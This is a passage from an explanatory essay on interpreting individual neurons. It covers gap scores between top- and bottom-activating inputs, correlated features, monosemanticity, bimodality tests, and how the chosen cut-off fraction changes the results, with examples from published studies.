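The response also depended on the training data. Suchsland and Wessel's first dataset contained almost no cold grids split into two large regions of opposite direction, which have a magnetisation near 0 despite being cold. The network misclassified every such grid they tried. They then trained new networks with these grids included. In one with 16 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, the weights formed crossing horizontal and vertical stripes. The neurons' sums had no clear overall relation to the magnetisation, but they showed traces of a relation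 to the grid's energy, which is lower when neighbouring spins agree.

The relation with magnetisation persisted only for strongly magnetised grids. If those grids fill the top and bottom groups, D for magnetisation could stay high in the new network even though magnetisation no longer explains the neurons' responses to most grids.

### When one response looks like several

Correlated features can make a specialised neuron look unspecialised. Suppose a neuron ranks photographs exactly by brightness and ignores everything else. Its D for brightness is 1. Any feature that correlates with brightness will also differ between the groups, and by more than one might expect. For bell-shaped distributions and q = 10%:

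| Correlation with brightness | D for the correlated feature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Selecting the brightest and darkest tenths exaggerates a modest correlation. If the amount of sky has a correlation of 0.8 with brightness, the gap score is only 0.03, and the neuron appears to respond to both sky and brightness.

A partial remedy is to group the features into families before scoring. The analyst calculates the correlations between features over the whole dataset, puts features with a correlation above, say, 0.5 in the same family, and measures the gap between the highest D in the leading family and the highest D outside it. The analyst can then conclude that the neuron is specialised in the brightness family, but needs a further check, such as comparing photographs of equal brightness, to find out which member of the family it responds to.

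In *Machines Learn to Infer Stellar Parameters Just by Looking*, Sedaghat, Romaniello and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on about 270,000 spectra of starlight from HARPS, an instrument for finding planets. The network compressed each spectrum into 128 numbers, each held by one unit. It received no information about the stars besides their spectra.

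Sedaghat and colleagues then compared the nodes with six known quantities using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Node 124 stood out for radial velocity, the speed at which a star approaches or recedes. Node 85 stood out for both temperature and surface gravity. No node stood out for the star's metal content, the amount of atmosphere the light had passed through, or the amount of noise.

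Node 85's values matched temperature almost one to one and gravity more loosely. Sedaghat and colleagues plotted temperature against gravity and found that the two were correlated in their sample, which consisted mostly of ordinary stars in the same stage of life. They concluded that the network could get most of the information it needed about gravity from temperature. In a sample with more giant stars, node 85 might well have appeared specialised for temperature alone.

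Similarly, *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers* (2022) found that two of the highest-ranked inputs to a network that identifies jets from top quarks were important mainly because they correlated with other inputs.

A profile can also understate a response, as it does for node 124. The node's values were symmetric around zero velocity, so stars approaching and receding at the same speed had similar values. One of its two groups would contain fast stars moving in both directions, and the other would contain slow ones. If the directions are evenly balanced, D for radial velocity cannot exceed 0.5, however closely the node's values follow speed. Adding absolute radial velocity as a separate feature would fix this.

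Some nodes seemed to matter only for part of the sample. When Sedaghat and colleagues changed the value of node 19 and reconstructed the spectra, only the spectra of stars cooler than about 4,500 K changed, and the changes were linked to the stars' luminosity. A profile over the whole sample could easily miss this. Because a single star accounted for about 20,000 of the spectra, they gave frequently observed stars less weight in training. Without that weighting, no node represented only the coolest stars.

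The network learned to represent temperature and velocity without labels, but its training included a term that encouraged each node to carry separate information. Ordinary hidden neurons are trained without such a term, so these results are weak evidence that they would specialise as cleanly.

For words, a family can be a set of tokens with related meanings. Takahashi and colleagues used a second score, semantic entropy, to test whether a neuron's most activating tokens form such a set. They calculated the similarity of every pair of these tokens, sorted the similarities into bins, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A low entropy means that most of the similarities fall in the same few bins. They interpret this as a sign of related meanings, but the entropy would also be low if every pair were equally unrelated, so the average similarity should be reported with the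 score.

### Specialised but not monosemantic

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. A specialised profile doesn't establish this, because the profile covers only the measured features. Suppose half of a neuron's top images show cats, the other half show the fronts of cars, and its bottom images show neither. If the analyst measured cats but not cars, the profile would have a D of 0.5 for cats and little else. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to beaches could look unspecialised because it has high values for brightness, blueness and outdoor scenes.

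*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately, using artificial data in which every relevant feature was known. Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. One of the first 25 numbers was close to 1 and the others were close to 0, which indicated the cluster. In each cluster, only one of the next 25 numbers determined the correct output. The last ten were irrelevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and received no cluster labels.

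Their specialisation score measures what share of a neuron's weights, in the geometric sense, belongs to the two numbers that matter for a single cluster c:

S = √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / √(w₁² + … + w₆₀²)

They calculated this for every cluster and called a neuron specialised if its highest value was at least 0.9. Their monosemanticity score M is the neuron's average squared activation on inputs from its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on each of the 25 clusters. A neuron that responds equally to every cluster has an M of 0.04.

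| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Average M of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with M above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |

The percentages of specialised neurons are calculated from very different totals. The ReLU network has the lowest percentage but the most specialised neurons, about 610, compared with about 330 for GELU and 140 for SwiGLU.

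More than half the specialised GELU neurons and about a third of the specialised ReLU neurons had an M of 0.5 or less. A specialised neuron can have a low M partly because of its bias. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on each of its cluster's two numbers, no other weights and no bias has an S of 1, the maximum. But the second number varies just as much in every other cluster, so the neuron is often active there, and its M is only 0.14. Raising the weight on the number that indicates the cluster to 3 and setting the bias to −2 keeps the neuron inactive on most inputs from other clusters, which raises its M to 0.90 while its S stays at 1.

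Comparing top and bottom groups would give yet another description of the version without a bias. D would be close to 1 for the number that determines the output and below 0.15 for membership of the cluster, since the cluster makes up only 4% of the data. An analyst would correctly call the neuron specialised in the number that determines its output, and would have no reason to mention the cluster.

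As a baseline, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of each network's trained weights 5,000 times. They did this separately for the weights on the inputs that indicate the cluster and the weights on those that determine the output, keeping the overall size of the weights in each set. This tests whether the alignment could arise just because training put large weights on the right sets of inputs. Almost no neuron reached 0.9. The baseline differs from an untrained network, but an untrained network's neurons would hardly reach 0.9 more often, since the chance that 60 random weights do so for any of the 25 clusters is about 3 in 10²⁰.

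In another experiment with 50 clusters, 99.5% of the specialised ReLU neurons had an M above 0.5, so the link between the two properties depends heavily on the task. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that in a simplified version of the problem, neurons with small random starting weights each align with one cluster early in training. The proof does not cover M. The experiments used well-separated clusters, which are rare in real images and texts.

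### Specialised but not important

A specialised neuron may hardly affect the output. In the network for identifying top quarks, for example, the Layer 2 nodes most active for top-quark jets were almost completely different from those most active for other jets. Yet models trained without the final two layers performed almost identically, so the nodes in those last layers were hardly needed, even if they separated the two kinds of jet cleanly.

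A neuron's importance has to be measured separately from its selectivity. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) scored neurons for selectivity and for how much accuracy the network lost without them. Abedsoltan and colleagues chose their active neurons with a quicker measure of importance, the size of a neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. This measure can understate the effect of removing neurons. In the ReLU network, the 217 neurons left out accounted for at most 0.1% of total importance, but removing them raised the test error from 0.054 to 0.085. Adjusting the output weights of the remaining neurons brought the error back to 0.054.

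Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, instead started by measuring how much each neuron affects a model's predictions, to find neurons that help language models predict rare words. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation in the last layer of models such as Pythia-410M, and measured how much the model's prediction error rose or fell. From a test text of 25,088 tokens, they kept correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

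A small group, 1.7% of the neurons, had a much larger effect than the rest. Another 10.9% had a moderate effect that declined steadily with rank, and the remaining 87.4% had very little. At early checkpoints of the same model, the top neurons followed the same trend as those ranked below them, then gradually diverged from it during training. These checkpoints serve much the same purpose as an untrained baseline.

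Liu and colleagues call the top-ranked neurons "rare token neurons", but the ranking only shows that these neurons affect the prediction of rare words. It leaves out common words, so a neuron with an equally large effect on those would rank just as high. The ranking also doesn't show what makes the neurons active. To find that out, an analyst could rank passages by a neuron's activation and compare how rare the next word is in the top and bottom groups. The difference, D, might be small even for an important neuron, since a neuron can be equally active before rare and common words and still affect the prediction of rare ones more.

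## Three kinds of bimodal distribution

If the scores of a whole layer formed two separate peaks, the gap between the peaks would be a natural boundary between specialised and unspecialised neurons. Two peaks can also appear in the activations of a single neuron, or in the values of a feature inside one of its groups. They mean something different in each case:

| Distribution | What two peaks may indicate | What else can cause them |
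|---|---|---|
| One neuron's activations over all inputs | An on/off detector | A dataset without middling inputs, or an activation function that flattens out at both ends |
| One feature's values inside the top or bottom group | A response to two kinds of input | A feature that already has two peaks in the whole dataset |
| The D values of all neurons in a layer | A split into specialised and unspecialised neurons | The use of a signed D, or weights that are still random |

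### One neuron's activations

If a neuron's activation is high when a concept is present and low when it is absent, a histogram of its activations should have two peaks. The best-known example is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model with 4,096 hidden units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). They then ran IMDB film reviews through the model and recorded each unit's value at the end of each review.

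The values of one unit formed two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value while the model was writing, it produced mostly positive reviews at 1 and mostly negative reviews at −1.

The choice of reviews probably made the peaks clearer. The reviews come from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, whose labelled part contains only "highly polar" reviews. According to a copy of the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, negative reviews score at most 4 out of 10 and positive ones at least 7, so reviews that score 5 or 6 are missing. A unit whose activation rose steadily with the score could therefore also have two peaks on this dataset, and only a dataset that includes lukewarm reviews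 could distinguish it from a switch.

The activation function can also produce peaks. Radford and colleagues passed the units' final values through tanh, which flattens out near 1 and −1. If the values before tanh follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the output has two peaks when their standard deviation exceeds 0.71. With a standard deviation of 1, the peaks are at ±0.96 and almost twice as high as the centre. For a sigmoid, the threshold is 1.41. An analyst can rule out this cause by plotting the values before tanh instead. This effect would not change the 92.30% accuracy, because tanh keeps the reviews in the same order.

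A neuron whose activations form two clear peaks can still be dispensable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron. Its accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of shorter film reviews it rose slightly. On the shorter reviews, most random sets of 100 units gave better results than the sentiment neuron alone. The other units evidently hold much of the same information.

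Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the units' final values depend heavily on the last words of a text. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each short review lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten lowered the accuracy to 50.30%. A histogram of final values may therefore partly separate texts by how they end. These tests used all the units, so they do not show how much the sentiment neuron's own value changed.

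A neuron can also be a good detector without its activations having two peaks. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in an image network that responds to curves of a particular orientation. It is active on 11% of inputs, because ReLU sets the rest to zero, and larger positive activations are steadily rarer. The strongest activations come from curves close to the ideal shape, and the weaker ones from curves that are too flat or at the wrong angle. Because curves vary by degrees, the distribution has one peak at zero and a long tail. The gated neurons in Gemma 3 4B also have a single peak at zero, even though they respond strongly in two directions.

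Neither peak of a bimodal distribution has to represent an "off" state. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted activations from the attention layers of RoBERTa, a language model. Most neurons had a single peak at zero, but one had two peaks, both away from zero. Calling the lower peak of such a neuron "inactive" would be a guess.

A histogram over all inputs can hide a clean separation between groups of inputs. Haider and colleagues plotted the activations of neurons in a Llama model separately for each of four news topics. Within each topic, the activations followed a nearly normal curve. Across the five datasets they tested, the average skewness was close to zero, and the average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The topics' curves overlapped little for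 the neurons with the highest activations and most for those with the lowest.

Adding such curves does not always produce several peaks. Two equally common topics with normally distributed activations of equal spread give two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, the best threshold already sorts 84% of inputs correctly, and D between the topics is 0.68. If the two kinds of film review had normal curves of equal spread, the sentiment neuron's accuracy of 92.3% would imply that their means are about 2.9 standard deviations apart, enough for two clear peaks.

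Haider and colleagues propose assigning each concept a range of a neuron's activations, centred on the concept's mean, instead of assigning the whole neuron to one concept. For one neuron associated with science and technology, stories near the middle of that range were about microprocessors. Stories near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet, and stories near the lower end touched on marathon running and elections. Haider and colleagues show only three stories for each position, so the example only illustrates the idea. But if a concept's range lies in the middle of a neuron's activations, few inputs with that concept will be in the top or bottom group, so comparing the two groups is likely to miss it.

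### A feature's values inside one group

Two peaks inside the top group suggest that a neuron responds to two kinds of input. The clearest case is a U-shaped response, in which both low and high values of a feature activate the neuron. Suppose a feature x follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the activation is x². With q = 10%, the groups are:

- top group: x below −1.64 or above 1.64
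- bottom group: x between −0.13 and 0.13

The top group has two peaks, just outside −1.64 and 1.64, while the bottom group sits close to zero. Both groups have a mean of 0, so comparing means shows no difference. Half the top inputs are above every bottom input and half are below them all, so the AUC is 0.5 and also shows no difference.

D does distinguish the two groups. Between −1.64 and 1.64, the top group's cumulative curve stays at 0.5, because half of the group lies below this range and half above it. The bottom group's curve climbs from 0 to 1 in the same range. D, the largest gap between the curves, is therefore 0.5, and it occurs at both ends of the range.

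A ReLU neuron in the first layer cannot respond in this way to one of its inputs, because its activation can only rise or only fall as that input increases. A neuron in the next layer can do so by adding the outputs of two earlier neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Their sum is the absolute value of x, which ranks the inputs exactly as x² does.

The two peaks have equal heights only if the lowest point of the U lies at the centre of the data. If that point moves half a standard deviation to the right, so that the activation is (x − 0.5)², about 90% of the top group has values below −1.34 and only 10% has values above 2.34. D rises to 0.90 and the AUC falls to 0.10. An analyst would conclude that the neuron responds more strongly to low values, and might dismiss the small peak on the right as a few odd inputs. To check, the analyst can split the top group at the gap between the peaks and compare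 each part with the bottom group. In this example D is 1 for both parts, because one lies entirely below the bottom group and the other entirely above it.

A feature can also have two peaks in the whole dataset. In a collection of daytime and night-time photographs, brightness will have one peak for bright images and another for dark ones. The top group of a neuron that doesn't respond to brightness will have the same two peaks. Plotting the whole dataset alongside the group lets the analyst check for this. Two peaks in the group are evidence of two responses only if they are absent from the dataset or much less pronounced there.

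This approach does not work for concepts, because a concept's histogram has two bars whenever some images in the group contain the concept and others don't. If a top group contains both cats and the fronts of cars, an analyst can instead count how many images contain only cats, only car fronts, or both. If most images contain only one of the two, the neuron may respond to each separately, although both could share a property that the analyst did not measure.

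For text, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, treat a neuron's most activating texts as a mixture of several components, each with its own meaning. Their method uses language models in four steps:

1. One model reads the top texts and lists everything that might explain the activations.
2. Another breaks this list into single conditions that can be tested.
3. The method converts the conditions into vectors and groups similar ones together.
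4. A model rewrites the description of each group over several rounds, using feedback on how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new texts.

The average number of meanings per neuron was between 4.5 and 5.5 in the four tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but only between 2.2 and 2.5 in the tested layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. The final averages were between 0.39 and 0.52 in Llama and between 0.55 and 0.66 in the other two models.

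The correlations are better evidence than the number of meanings. The method groups phrases that a language model wrote about the texts, so a neuron with one broad response could receive several meanings if the model described that response in several ways. Annotators also found the top sentences for random directions in BERT meaningful, so it would help to know how many meanings the method finds for a random direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may depend on the quality and diversity of the texts. A practical check would be to measure features of the texts in each group and see whether any separate the groups.

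### Peaks created by the selection

Discarding the middle of the ranking can create two peaks in a feature that has only one. This happens when an analyst plots the top and bottom groups together in a single histogram. Suppose that a neuron's activation and a feature both follow a standard normal distribution and that the feature tends to rise with the activation in a straight line. With q = 10%, the two groups together look like this:

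| Correlation between feature and activation | Group means | Standard deviation in each group | Height at zero, relative to the highest point | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ±0.53 | 0.96 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | ±0.88 | 0.89 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.6 | ±1.05 | 0.84 | 87% | 2 |
| 0.8 | ±1.40 | 0.68 | 22% | 2 |

The group means are ±1.755 times the correlation, because 1.755 is the average of the highest 10% of a standard normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined histogram has a single, almost flat top. A second peak appears at a correlation of about 0.51, and at 0.8 the histogram looks as if it came from two separate populations.

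In the full dataset, the feature has one peak and the neuron responds to it gradually. Selecting only the top and bottom activating inputs produces two peaks, but these show only that the feature is correlated with the activation, which D already measures. Omitting film reviews with scores of 5 and 6 has a similar effect.

The simplest remedy is to plot the groups separately. In this example each group has only one peak, whatever the correlation, but the top group of the U-shaped neuron still has two. A scatter plot of the feature against the activation for all inputs, including the middle ones, is more informative because it can show whether the response is a slope, a step or a U.

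### The D values of a layer

In the distribution of D over a layer, each data point is a neuron. Suppose 60 of a layer's 512 neurons respond strongly to brightness and the rest ignore it. With 1,000 photographs in each group, the 452 neurons that ignore brightness would have D values near the chance average of 0.04, and the 60 that respond to it would form a second peak at higher values.

A signed D, however, has two peaks even when no neuron responds to anything. The largest gap between two random groups is never exactly zero, and it is positive about as often as negative. The values therefore cluster on both sides of zero, with few near it, as they did for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' image classes.

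Random weights can make the two peaks much larger. In an untrained first layer, a neuron's weights are as likely to have a positive sum as a negative one, so about half the neurons activate more on bright photographs and half activate more on dark ones. If brightness varies as much between photographs as pixel values vary within one, and all the distributions are bell-shaped, then at q = 10% about 44% of the neurons would have a signed D above 0.8 or below −0.8, and only about 11% would have one between −0.2 and 0.2. A histogram of the trained layer is evidence about learning only if it differs from this untrained pattern.

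Two kinds of specialised neuron can also form a peak near the chance average. Some are active on so few inputs that their top groups consist mostly of arbitrarily chosen inputs with zero activation, which lowers D. Others may specialise in a feature that the analyst did not measure. Near-copies of one neuron can also form a peak at high D, so it is worth checking the correlations between their activations before counting 60 separate brightness detectors.

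The specialised group will often be too small to form a peak. In the study of neurons that affect the prediction of rare words, the group with the largest effects was 1.7% of the neurons. In a layer of 512, that would be about nine neurons, which would look more like a tail than a peak in a histogram.

### Testing for two peaks

The bimodality coefficient, BC, is easy to calculate for thousands of neurons. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace it to a 1990 manual for the statistics package SAS. For n values it is

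BC = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here s is the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and k is the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3. With many values, the denominator is approximately the kurtosis. BC is 1/3 for a normal distribution, 5/9 (about 0.556) for a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and 1 for a distribution with only two distinct values. Analysts take a BC above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

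The formula is easy to get wrong because some software returns ordinary kurtosis instead of excess kurtosis. Values split equally between two points form the most bimodal distribution possible, but entering their ordinary kurtosis as k would give a BC of only 0.25.

Even when calculated correctly, BC can be high because a distribution is skewed. Pfister and colleagues made a strongly skewed set of 100 values with one peak, and a similar set with a second peak. The set with one peak had the higher BC. This is a serious problem for ReLU neurons, because BC would classify many that are rarely active as bimodal. If the curve detector's positive activations follow an exponential distribution exactly, the neuron's BC is 0.73, although its only peak is at zero.

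Conversely, BC can miss two peaks in a symmetric distribution. Two equally large normal groups form two peaks once their means are more than two standard deviations apart, but BC does not exceed 5/9 until they are about 3.7 apart. In the table of correlations, the distribution for 0.6 has two peaks but a BC of only 0.44. BC also has no known probability distribution, so there is no formula for a p-value.

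The dip test does give a p-value. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest gap between the sample's cumulative curve and that of the closest one-peaked distribution, which makes it the KS distance between the two. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large in a sample from a uniform distribution, the one-peaked distribution that is hardest to distinguish from one with several peaks.

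This choice makes the test cautious. Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2020), in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, applied it to two normal groups of 15,500 points each. Even with that much data, the dip usually became significant only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. In *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, only eight of 22,283 genes measured in 200 samples had a significant dip at the 5% level. If every gene had followed a uniform distribution, about 1,100 would have passed by chance. On another measure, the bimodality index, 1,596 genes exceeded the recommended threshold. A claim that a certain share of neurons is bimodal is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

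A small second peak is especially hard to detect with the dip test. If a share p of the values forms a separate peak, the dip can be at most about p/2, however far away that peak is. With 200 inputs, the dip has to exceed 0.037 to be significant, so the second peak needs to contain about 7% of them. The required share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so it falls to about 1% for 10,000. Crosswalks appear in 1% of the images, so a neuron that switched on exactly when an image contained one would be at the limit of detection. In a layer of 512 neurons, a peak in the D values would need to contain about 24 neurons.

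Repeated values cause false positives instead. If brightness takes only whole numbers from 0 to 10, and two of these values each account for a tenth of the photographs, the dip is at least 0.05. A dip that large is significant with 1,000 photographs, even if the histogram has one peak. Adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each score removes most of this effect.

*Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compared BC and the dip test in 1,760 simulations that varied the distance between two groups, their relative sizes, the skewness and the sample size. The two measures generally agreed, but skewness made both more likely to indicate two peaks. Freeman and Dale also tested whether two normal curves fit the data better than one, and by that standard nearly every distribution was bimodal. Two normal curves can fit a skewed distribution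 better than one even when it has a single peak, so a better fit is weak evidence of two peaks.

Pfister and colleagues recommend using both the bimodality coefficient (BC) and the dip test, and trusting the result mainly when the two agree. When they disagree, the analyst should look at the skewness, the kurtosis and the histogram. For ReLU neurons, a high BC with a non-significant dip test may mean only that the neuron is rarely active, or it may mean that a second peak is too small for the dip test to detect.

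A plot can suggest peaks that the underlying distribution doesn't have. Thrun and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a uniform distribution and plotted them with several common tools at their default settings. A histogram and two kinds of smoothed plot appeared to show several peaks, although the dip test gave a p-value of 0.44. These plots change with the bin width or the amount of smoothing, so an analyst should try several settings and check that both peaks remain.

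## How the cut-off fraction changes the result

D can change with the cut-off fraction q, which the analyst chooses, even when the neuron and the photographs stay the same. For the twenty photographs, D for brightness was 0.8 at q = 25%. At q = 10%, each group has two photographs, with brightness values of 8 and 9 at the top and 2 and 4 at the bottom, so D is 1. At q = 50%, which puts every photograph in one group or the other, D is 0.6.

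Some of this variation in D is noise. D is 0.67 at q = 15% and 0.75 at q = 20%, and with one photograph in each group it would be 1 for almost any neuron. But D also depends systematically on q, and the best q for a neuron that responds gradually to a common feature is a poor choice for one that responds sharply to a rare concept.

### A gradual response

Suppose a neuron's activation a and a feature f both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between them. Let z be the activation that a share q of the inputs exceed, so that the top group has a > z and the bottom group has a < −z. The feature's distributions in the two groups are mirror images of each other, and their cumulative curves are furthest apart at f = 0. D is therefore

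D(q) = P(f ≤ 0 | a < −z) − P(f ≤ 0 | a > z)

Because of the mirror symmetry, the first probability is 1 minus the second, which gives

D(q) = 1 − 2P(f ≤ 0 | a > z)

At q = 50% this equals (2/π) arcsin ρ. Other values of q require numerical integration:

| Correlation | q = 50% | q = 25% | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
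| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| D needed at the 5% level, 10,000 inputs | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.192 |

A neuron with a correlation of 0.5 can have a D of 0.33 or 0.87, depending only on q. A correlation of 0.3 at q = 1% gives a slightly higher D than a correlation of 0.8 at q = 50%. D values from studies that used different cut-offs therefore aren't comparable, and a rule such as "specialised if D is above 0.5" is meaningless without a value for q.

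Psychologists have long known about this problem because they often select people with very high or very low scores on one measure and compare them on another. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, cite an early example from 1900, in which Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. They show by simulation that leaving out the middle inflates correlation coefficients, and advise against comparing such coefficients with each other or pooling them across studies. For bell-shaped data, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as about 0.62 if the analyst keeps only the top and bottom quarters, 0.72 with the top and bottom tenths, and 0.84 with the top and bottom hundredths.

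The slope of a regression line does not have this problem, because selecting extreme groups leaves it unbiased (Preacher, 2015). If the analyst rescales the activation and the feature to a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset, the slope estimates the full correlation, 0.5 in this example, at every q. This works only if the feature changes linearly with the activation.

### The 27% rule

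A smaller q raises D but leaves fewer inputs in each group. With 10,000 inputs and a correlation of 0.1, D is 2.3 times the critical value at q = 50%, 2.6 times at 25%, 2.3 times at 10%, and 1.1 times at 1%. The D at q = 1% is therefore the least certain in that row of the table, even though it is the highest.

For a weak relation, a short calculation gives the best compromise. The feature's average in the top group is ρφ(z)/q, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. The bottom group has the same average with a minus sign, so the difference in means is 2ρφ(z)/q. With N inputs in the dataset, each group has qN of them, and the standard error of the difference is about √(2/(qN)). Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

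ρ√(2N) × φ(z)/√q

Only the last factor depends on q. It is largest when φ(z) = 2qz, which happens at z = 0.612 and q = 27%. The same cut-off is best for the KS test, because D is about 0.4 times the difference in means when the relation is weak, and the critical value of D falls at the same rate as the standard error of that difference as the groups get larger.

According to Preacher and colleagues, T. L. Kelley first derived the result in a 1928 study of job placement. In 1939 Kelley applied it to validating test questions, where it became known as the twenty-seven per cent rule. An examiner ranks the students by total score, takes the top and bottom 27%, and checks whether the top group answered a question correctly more often. The method for neurons is similar, with activation in place of the total score and a concept in place of a correct answer.

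Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, studied how precisely one can estimate the correlation between a test question and the total score from the two groups. Groups of 27% were best only when the correlation was close to zero, and groups of 20% were best when it was 0.4. Feldt still saw no reason to change the usual practice of using 27%, because it remained highly efficient. Preacher and colleagues cite one study in which the best fraction falls towards 21% as the correlation grows, and two in which it rises.

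The disagreement has little practical importance because φ(z)/√q is nearly flat around its peak:

| q | φ(z)/√q as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 33% | 99% |
| 27% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 1% | 42% |

Activations are often skewed rather than bell-shaped, but this changes the best q only slightly. The simulation study *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* found about the same optimum for every distribution it tried except the uniform one. If the feature rises linearly with the activation, the calculation above gives 24% for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, and one third for a uniform distribution.

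These results concern the best way to form two groups, but an analyst who has already measured a feature on every input doesn't need to form groups. Preacher and colleagues stress that discarding the middle of a complete dataset doesn't increase power. For a weak linear relation, comparing the top and bottom 27% is about as precise as calculating an ordinary correlation from 81% of the inputs. That figure falls to 62% when comparing the top and bottom 10%, and to 14% when comparing the top and bottom 1%.

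Extreme groups are useful when the feature is expensive to measure. An analyst may have activations for 10,000 images but only enough money to have people label 200 of them. With the number of labels fixed, power keeps increasing as the groups become more extreme. By a formula from Preacher and colleagues, labeling 100 images from the top tenth and 100 from the bottom tenth provides about as much power as labeling 650 images chosen at random. This again assumes a straight-line relation.

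### A rare concept

A neuron that detects a rare concept needs a much smaller q. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 10,000 images (0.5%), and a neuron activates more strongly on those 50 than on any of the others. The bottom group then contains no images with the concept, so D equals the concept's share of the top group.

| q | Images in the top group | Share with the concept (D) | D needed at the 5% level |
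|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% | 0.272 |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 0.192 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 0.061 |
| 27% | 2,700 | 1.9% | 0.037 |

No neuron could get a higher D, because if a share r of the inputs contain a concept, D cannot exceed r/q once q is larger than r. The cut-off that suits a weak gradual response would therefore give this perfect detector a D of 0.019. Even at q = 10%, its D would be 0.05, lower than that of a feature whose correlation with the activation was only 0.04. An analyst who sorted the neuron's row of the results table by D would find weakly related features, such as brightness or sharpness, above the concept the neuron detects perfectly.

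A low D here does not make the finding doubtful. The standard KS formula gives a p-value of 0.16 at q = 10%, but ties make the formula far too conservative for concepts. If the concept were unrelated to the activation, all 50 images would fall into the same group with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. For concepts, it is therefore worth reporting D with an exact or permutation p-value and the highest D that the concept's frequency allows.

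The best q for a perfect detector is r. A larger q dilutes the top group, while a smaller one leaves D at 1 and increases the noise. But each concept has its own frequency, so an analyst who doesn't yet know what a neuron responds to can't know which q to choose.

Only the top group has to be small for the concept to stand out, so using a larger reference group helps a little. With 10,000 inputs, comparing the top 1% with all the others, rather than with the bottom 1%, lowers the critical value from 0.192 to 0.137. But the reference group then includes the middle of the ranking, so D also falls when the response is gradual.

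### When the label changes

Changing q can also change which feature has the highest D. Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on crosswalks, which appear in 1% of a set of images, and somewhat less strongly on zebras, which appear in another 4%. All other images activate it even less.

| q | Crosswalks in the top group | Zebras in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% |
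| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 8% |

At q = 1% the neuron looks like a crosswalk detector, but from 5% upwards zebras have a higher D than crosswalks, so it looks like a zebra detector. Both labels describe part of the response, and only a comparison of several cut-offs would suggest that the neuron might respond to black and white stripes.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured how often labels change in this way. Their method finds the image regions where a neuron's activation lies within a chosen range and compares them with regions that people have marked as showing a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both divided by the area in either. The neuron's label is the highest-scoring combination of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky".

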